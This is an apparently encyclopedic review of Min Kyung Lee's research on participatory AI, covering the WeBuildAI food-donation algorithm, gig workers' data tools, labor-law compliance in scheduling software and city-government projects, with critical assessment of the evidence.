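A model that correctly predicts 83 percent of someone's choices will still get some of their votes wrong. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which voting rules can tolerate such mistakes. "Virtual democracy" is their term for predicting how people would vote on each decision and counting the predictions as votes. Ideally, the result would be the same as if the people had voted themselves.

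They assume that each voter has a true ranking and that the software produces a noisy copy of it. The probability of a particular copy is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order and φ is a number between 0 and 1. When φ is close to 0, nearly every copy is perfect, and when it is close to 1, the copies are almost random.

Their main theorem says that the Borda rule keeps two options in the right order, with high probability, if their true scores are far enough apart. It assumes that the software is right more than half the time about pairs a given number of places apart. Then, for any small number ε, a large enough gap in average score keeps the chance of reversing the two options to at most ε^n, where n is the number of voters, so the chance shrinks exponentially as voters are added. The theorem gives no guarantee for options with nearly equal scores.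 In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, most mistakes were between close competitors.

A second theorem is about rules that rank one option above another when most voters do, provided that these majorities form a consistent order. Kahng and his coauthors proved that prediction errors can overturn such a ranking even when the majorities are large.

For example, 100 voters might rank ten pantries, with 55 putting P first and Q second, and 45 putting Q first and P last. P beats Q by 55 to 45. If the software swaps neighboring pantries a fifth of the time, 11 of the 55 votes for P over Q become votes for Q over P. Almost none of the other 45 change, because P and Q are at opposite ends of those rankings. Q then wins by about 56 to 44.

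The Borda rule would have put Q ahead from the start, by 845 points to 495, and the errors would not change that. But Q would have won even though a majority preferred P. The theorem shows that Borda results are stable, not that they are fairer. Kahng and colleagues caution that the two theorems measure the gaps between options differently and are not directly comparable.

The first theorem gives the food charity a good reason to choose Borda, but not a guarantee. The proof treats the errors in different people's models as independent. If many of the models miss a preference for medium-sized organizations, their errors will point in the same direction, and adding voters won't cancel them out. The charity also had only 23 models, three of which accounted for nearly half the votes.

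### Five months of past donations

The WeBuildAI team tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed between March and August 2018. There were 380 eligible recipient organizations.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of organizations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
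| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The charity had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives. In the simulation the drives were slightly shorter, and the food went to somewhat poorer areas.

The more even distribution is weak evidence for the value of participation, because choosing recipients at random was even more equal, with a Gini index of 32. The shift toward poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' priorities mattered, since random choice would not favor need. But the researchers never compared their algorithm with one that the staff or a few engineers had designed on their own, which might have done just as well.

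The simulation also didn't test whether the chosen organization would accept the donation or whether a volunteer would make the trip, which were some of the hardest parts of the job. It did exclude organizations that were closed or could not handle the type of food.

The case for participation therefore depends more on how people felt about the process. All the participants said that including different groups made the algorithm seem fairer to them, as research on procedural justice would predict. Eight came to think more highly of the charity, some because they had learned how difficult its decisions were. The employees learned that they disagreed about what size of organization to favor, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than the employees had assumed.

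One donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A pantry that joined the service later would not have met them, so it is unclear whether it would also consider the algorithm fair.

### Who had a vote

The people who would eat the food did not take part, and staff at the recipient organizations represented them. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know how the food reaches their pantry, and that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. The first reason is not very convincing, because the clients interviewed for the 2017 study had clear opinions about who should get food first, and one suggested a collective vote on how to determine need.

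All the participants were white except one, who was Asian. The researchers say this reflects the people who volunteer and work for nonprofits in Pittsburgh, and they planned to recruit more people from minority groups. In the earlier interviews, a Black volunteer had noticed how choosing the closest pantry would affect Black neighborhoods, but WeBuildAI had no Black participants to raise such a problem.

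The participants themselves gave the staff 46 percent of the votes. Thirteen of the 15 gave the staff the largest share because the staff knew the whole operation. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the researchers simply handed control to the charity. Still, the staff's models put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than on other factors, while the other groups spread their weights more evenly. One volunteer who cared most about poverty, income and food access trusted the charity less after seeing this, though she still called the algorithm fair. The clients had no say in the weights.

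Some critics have broader doubts about participatory AI, in which stakeholders help decide what an AI system should do and how. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers, including *WeBuildAI*, and interviewed 12 researchers. Most projects consulted people only once, and only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features or goals. None let them reject the use of AI. WeBuildAI did better than most on the first two points, because participants returned for several sessions and the algorithm's factors came from interviews with them. But the charity had decided to build an algorithm before Lee's team asked anyone what the algorithm should do.

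Delgado and coauthors also object to treating a model of someone's preferences as a substitute for the person. A model records what someone thought at one time and may become outdated. The WeBuildAI sessions support this concern, because some participants changed their minds while building their models. Lee's team had planned an online system in which people could join at any time and update their models. One of the interviewed researchers defended the use of models in a similar system on practical grounds, because people cannot vote 100 times a day.

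More recently, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) have argued in *Designing for Proactive Accountability* that participation often gives communities a voice but no power to enforce what they decide. They held workshops with 25 people from Detroit's food sovereignty movement, who proposed community-owned cooperatives as a better model.

WeBuildAI would fall short of that standard because its design did not bind the charity to keep the algorithm or the voting weights. Lee and colleagues accept that a technical tool is not enough to empower people who lack time, money or a car. The criticism seems fairer for the weights than for individual deliveries, where participants wanted dispatchers to be free to disagree with the algorithm.

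### What the charity put into use

Few sources describe what happened next. By 2019, Lee's team had built the recommendations into the charity's existing database software, but still described a field deployment as the next step. That year, Kahng and colleagues wrote about an "implemented" matching system that used Borda voting. Both descriptions would fit a working tool that was not yet in regular use.

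In 2016, 412 Food Rescue had also launched Food Rescue Hero, a technology platform for organizations that want to run their own food rescues. According to Lee's University of Texas at Austin website, Food Rescue Hero has adopted the WeBuildAI algorithm, but the site gives no date.

The platform does have a similar feature. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, an undated article on Food Rescue Hero's website, describes "Suggested Nonprofits", which recommends recipients using several factors, including the time since their last donation. People make the final decision. Ridge does not mention Lee's research, personal models or voting, and does not say when the feature launched. The feature could instead have come from a separate matching algorithm that Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019), including Lizarondo, developed with data from the same charity, also to make its distribution fairer. Lee's statement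 is therefore the only direct evidence that the charity adopted WeBuildAI.

Ridge reports that the organizations in the lowest quarter for food rescues have doubled their number of rescues since the feature launched. This is encouraging, but it does not establish the effect of the feature, let alone of WeBuildAI. There is no comparison group, organizations chosen for their low numbers often improve anyway, and growth in donations could also have raised the count. A more rigorous test might have been possible, since *AI-based Volunteer Engagement for Crowdsourcing Food Rescue Platforms* describes a randomized trial that another research team ran with Food Rescue Hero in its work on recruiting volunteers.

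## Worker and public-sector AI at the University of Texas at Austin, 2020 to 2026

Lee joined UT Austin's School of Information, where she directs the Human-AI Interaction Lab, as an assistant professor in January 2020. In March 2026 the school announced that she had been recommended for tenure and promotion to associate professor (*Professors Min Kyung Lee and Sarah Norris Recommended for Promotion*, 2026). By December 2026 her UT Austin profile listed her as associate professor and director of doctoral studies, although the biography on the same page still gave her old title. Neither page gives the date the promotion took effect.

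In WeBuildAI, the charity wanted a fairer algorithm and shared its records. But much of Lee's research in Austin is about systems whose owners took no part in it, such as Uber's app. Her team has had to get data from workers instead, and to try to change the systems through lawmakers and regulators.

### What drivers saw in their own data

In October 2020 Lee, Haiyi Zhu of Carnegie Mellon and others began a five-year project on gig work with $2 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF). For *Algorithmic Management Reimagined for Workers and by Workers* (2022), Angie Zhang, Lee and two colleagues held design sessions in which rideshare drivers proposed changes to the software that managed them, aimed at improving their well-being. According to Lee's CV, the paper won an honorable mention for best paper at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference.

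Some of the drivers' ideas involved using their own records. Many suspected that Uber offered better "Quests" (bonuses for completing a set number of trips in a limited time) to new or inactive drivers, but they had no way to prove it. Uber lets drivers download their data, and Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2023), in *Stakeholder-Centered AI Design*, turned those files into data probes, displays of work data used to prompt people to explain their experience and propose changes. A co-founder of the Independent Drivers Guild of Illinois, a paid adviser to the team, suggested letting drivers compare themselves with the rest of the city and plan a week's work.

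Twelve Uber drivers in Chicago, where the city publishes trip and fare data, each spent about two hours with the probes on a video call. Four of the probes showed past work: an animation of one day's trips, a chart of earnings by hour, a calendar shaded darker on better-paid days, and a map of pickups and drop-offs. The fifth, the Work Planner, estimated what a driver would earn in a week.

A driver entered the hours, days and neighborhoods he planned to work, along with the weather and his expenses. The Planner picked out the matching trips from Chicago's data for June 2022 and took their average fare and average length. It then made two calculations:

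- trips per week = (60 ÷ average trip length in minutes) × share of time with passengers × hours worked
- weekly earnings = average fare × trips per week

Suppose the matching trips average 20 minutes and $15, and the driver works 40 hours a week with passengers in the car 55 percent of the time. That gives him 22 hours of rides, or 66 trips, for $990 in fares. If the platform keeps 25 percent, he has $742.50 before tips and expenses. Both percentages were the defaults.

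The weak point is the 55 percent, which the driver sets himself and which stays the same whatever hours or neighborhoods he chooses. If fares and trip lengths are similar, a quiet Tuesday afternoon can look as good as a busy Saturday night, even though he would spend much of the afternoon waiting. This matters less for a tool meant to start a conversation than for one that drivers would rely on to choose their hours.

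The probes worked well for starting conversations. One driver thought he had worked 15 days in June, but his calendar showed 25. Another said he kept Sundays for his family but had worked half of them. Nine of the 12 drivers worried about carjackings and shootings, and several said they avoided some of the best-paid hours and neighborhoods for that reason. Most saw no reason to change their schedules. A planner that only maximized earnings would have sent drivers to places they had good reasons to avoid.

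Drivers also explained things that the data could not show. One man stopped work during the slow hours around midday to look after his father, though software might have attributed the break to low demand. He didn't mention his father when he listed the circumstances that affected his work or when he saw the hourly chart, but only when he looked at the calendar. Another driver's Uber record was empty at odd hours in June because Lyft was offering a bonus then.

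Few of the drivers in Lee's 2015 study had wanted more control over their assignments, but nearly all worked part time. Ten of the 12 drivers in Chicago needed the income for basic expenses, and they often complained unprompted about lack of control. One watched the animation and said it proved he wasn't imagining that the app kept sending him to places he didn't want to go. Another remembered a ride that took him the wrong way when he was trying to get home for the night.

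Zhang and colleagues present these as instances of unfair algorithmic management, but the records are weak evidence for that. They show where the rides went but not which other requests were available at the time, so they would look the same whether the platform was steering a driver against his wishes or had nothing better to offer him.

### Data for lawmakers

A driver's apparent wage can vary greatly depending on what is counted. In *Data Probes as Boundary Objects for Technology Policy Design*, Zhang, Rana and colleagues (2024) describe two studies of drivers' pay in Seattle that were released on the same day. The city's researchers estimated average earnings of $9.73 an hour after expenses, while a study sponsored by Uber and Lyft put the median at $23.25. Critics replied that the companies' study had counted tips, left out time spent waiting for requests, and assumed low expenses because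 it treated most drivers as casual.

Zhang and Lee worked with Veena Dubal, a law professor who has argued for a ban on pay that algorithms set individually for each worker. They showed data probes to 12 people involved in rideshare policy, including organizers, litigators, policy advisers and one lawmaker. They concluded that probes could help people who had never driven for a platform understand its practices, give groups with different expertise something to discuss, and help drivers organize. They suggested using probes to train policymakers, but warned that the data are hard to get and that sharing them could put workers at risk.

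Only one of the 12 was a lawmaker, so the study is better evidence of what advocates would like to show lawmakers than of what would persuade them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), another group's study of pay at Uber, mentions the probes in its review of attempts to redesign gig work with workers.

### Gig2Gether

Drivers would have to pool their records to establish that pay is falling across a city, but they also compete with one another. For *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Lee and her collaborators interviewed policy experts and held design sessions with workers, who generally preferred to share combined rather than individual figures with their peers. Lee also co-organized a workshop that year, described in *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance*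 (2024), on groups and tools that put workers' data to use. One example was FairFare, which workers use to find out how much commission a platform takes.

The team then built a web app for people who drive for Uber, look after pets through Rover or freelance through Upwork (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, *Gig2Gether*, 2025). Users record income and expenses, see how their earnings change over time and find guidance on taxes. They can also post "stories" about a problem or a strategy, and choose whether other workers, policymakers or advocates can see each one. The paper won an honorable mention at CHI 2025.

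The researchers recruited 16 workers for a trial. Two dropped out after the first interview, one because he feared taking part would break Uber's rules. The other 14 used the app for seven days and recorded 120 income entries, 20 expenses and 27 stories. Safety was the most common subject. One pet sitter pointed out in an interview that sitters have to pass background checks but clients don't. A driver described tracking small fees the platform had failed to pay and suing for them in small claims court.

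Another driver, with more than ten years' experience, remembered making almost $40 an hour in Uber's early days. He had never wanted to try the tracking apps that other drivers recommended, but he liked this one and wanted to use its charts to show his friends how far pay had fallen.

The usage figures should be discounted somewhat because participants were paid for using the tool. They earned $15 for each day they posted an entry or a story, and another $35 if they posted on all seven days, viewed their trends, tried the planner and "liked" another worker's story. Uber drivers could upload a file of past trips instead of doing the last three. Hsieh and colleagues cite likes between drivers and pet sitters as a sign of interest across platforms, but some workers may have given those likes to earn the bonus. The interviews are more convincing. Several people said it was a relief to learn that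 others had the same problems.

The page for comparing workers' combined statistics contained no real user data during the trial, and the planner used made-up figures. The trial therefore tested bookkeeping and storytelling. Participants liked the idea of pooled data, which might settle an argument about wages, but the trial did not test it. They allowed policymakers to see at least 23 of the 27 stories, which suggests that they were willing to be heard, although only workers took part in the trial.

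### Labor law inside scheduling software

Lee was lead investigator on a $750,000 NSF project, begun in 2022, to make work-management software accountable to the law. Many employers now use software to comply with the law. The project studied shift scheduling in shops and restaurants because it is one of the few areas of algorithmic management where laws are already in force.

Since 2015 several American cities and one state have passed Fair Workweek laws. These generally require employers to post schedules two weeks ahead, pay workers extra ("premium pay") for late changes, offer open shifts to current staff before hiring, and leave 9 to 11 hours between shifts on consecutive days. Lynn, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, checked the websites of 38 scheduling products and found that 32 advertised help with labor law. They also interviewed eight regulators,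 six attorneys who defend employers, four worker advocates, seven managers and 13 workers.

The first difficulty was turning the law into code. The rule about offering shifts to current staff involves both hiring and scheduling, which different parts of the software handle, and one attorney said that neither he nor the vendors were sure where to put it. Programmers wanted exact instructions, but some regulators kept their guidance deliberately vague because a precise rule would also show employers how to get around it. Both sides had a point, and clearer writing alone would not have resolved the conflict. Money was another obstacle. One regulator said that if a place the size of Hoboken passed its own scheduling law, no software company would build a special version for it.

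Scheduling software that followed the law could still fail in a busy restaurant. New York City requires employers to get a worker's consent to a late schedule change by the start of the shift, but managers are reluctant to interrupt someone's work to record it while customers are waiting. Some systems let the manager choose the reason for a change, and regulators had seen managers choose one that avoided premium pay.

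Screen design also mattered. One vendor made giving up premium pay the default, and workers had to decline that before they could see the option to accept the money. The regulator helping the vendor told the vendor that this was cheating. Another product marked a rest period that was too short with a small triangle. A manager who used it said the triangle was easy to overlook, and she wished the software would refuse to make the schedule.

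This complicates Lee's earlier work on procedural justice, in which people could openly move snacks around on a grid until they were satisfied. A worker who must click past a waiver to claim her pay also has some control over the outcome, but the design pushes her to give up that control.

Regulators had trouble using the records as evidence. Schedules often did not match timesheets, and employers' claimed exemptions often conflicted with payroll. The laws require a good-faith estimate of a worker's hours, but regulators said the laws did not specify how far the actual schedule could differ from it. A ticked box shows that a worker agreed to a change, but not whether a manager pressured them. In Seattle, employers who want to avoid premium pay for some changes must also talk to the worker one on one. A regulator said workers never reported such a conversation, even when the software had recorded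 their agreement.

Buying compliance software did not guarantee compliance. One family that ran a franchise had asked its corporate office to recommend a product, and a regulator remembered the owner crying on the phone after learning how many violations they had. Yet an attorney believed he had won lower settlements by showing that his clients had tried to comply by using such software, which suggests that employers may get credit for using a product even when it does not work.

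Some interviewees also saw advantages in good software, which could expose managers who edit workers' hours and help advocates answer companies that say the law is impossible to follow. Lynn and colleagues interviewed no software vendors. Their account of the vendors' mistakes and motives comes from regulators and attorneys who had dealt with the vendors, and the vendors might have described the same disputes differently.

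### City governments and current projects

Lee's public-sector research began with homelessness services in Austin, including an evaluation of the Downtown Austin Community Court's program from 2021 to 2023. A related 2024 CHI paper was about labeling social workers' case notes so that the data would serve the goals of both the organization and its staff. *Data and Technology for Equitable Public Administration* (2025), on the challenges and needs of city government employees, won an honorable mention at CSCW, a conference on collaborative computing. Lee lists the Austin Transportation Department and King County, Washington, among her current partners.

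Cities buy much of their AI from private companies, so participatory design at city hall may come too late to affect the product. In *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025), Saxena, Kahn and colleagues, including Lee, propose writing participation into the contract, for instance by requiring vendors to hold workshops with residents. Lee was a panelist at a July 2024 event with the White House science office, and the paper describes a workshop that followed it. Amsterdam already asks vendors to show how they will involve citizens, but it is still working out how to evaluate their answers.

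Saxena and colleagues write that there is limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI, and they warn of "pseudo-participation". Lee helped organize another workshop for CHI 2026, with "proof of impact" in its title.

Three of her current grants are for quite different subjects. The first is a $2 million NSF project, from 2023 to 2027, on urban air mobility (travel and transport by small aircraft within cities). Lee leads the Austin part, on traffic management systems that are fair and that communities help design. Fairness is an issue partly because flight paths determine whose homes the aircraft fly over.

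The second, ALGOSH, is a Swedish-funded project on how algorithmic management affects health and safety at work. It has 24 million kronor in funding and runs from 2023 to 2029. Lee is one of several co-investigators. ALGOSH follows a smaller Swedish project on warehouse and transport workers.

The third, which the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network have funded since October 2025, examines whether responsible use of generative AI is related to companies' financial performance. A positive result would help people who argue for such practices inside companies, but it could also arise because profitable companies can afford to be more careful.

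### What Lee means by alignment

On her website, Lee writes that participatory AI "can better align AI with stakeholder priorities". She gave keynote talks on the opportunities and challenges of participatory AI at the University of Michigan and Kansas State University in 2024. That September, she organized a workshop with Whitney Nelson, Angie Zhang and Jonathan Lynn on developing a research agenda for "human-AI alignment" across disciplines.

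AI safety researchers often use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and many of them worry that highly capable systems might pursue other goals. Lee uses the term more broadly and applies it to more everyday problems. She describes her procedural justice framework as a response to "the misalignment between AI assumptions and stakeholder priorities". A planner that treats a man's hours with his father as a reaction to slow business would be misaligned in this sense, even if it did exactly what its programmers intended. Lynn, Lee and their coauthors also write about aligning software with the law, meaning both how well the software achieves the law's purpose and how well the law suits the needs of software development.

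Participation is a sensible remedy for wrong assumptions, because the driver can tell the programmer about his father. It is harder to see how participation would align a system with people who want opposite things. A manager trying to keep labor costs down and a worker owed premium pay may understand each other and still disagree. In WeBuildAI, stakeholders settled their differences by voting, and the charity had agreed to build the result. Uber drivers and restaurant workers can propose changes to the software that manages them, but the companies decide whether to adopt those changes.
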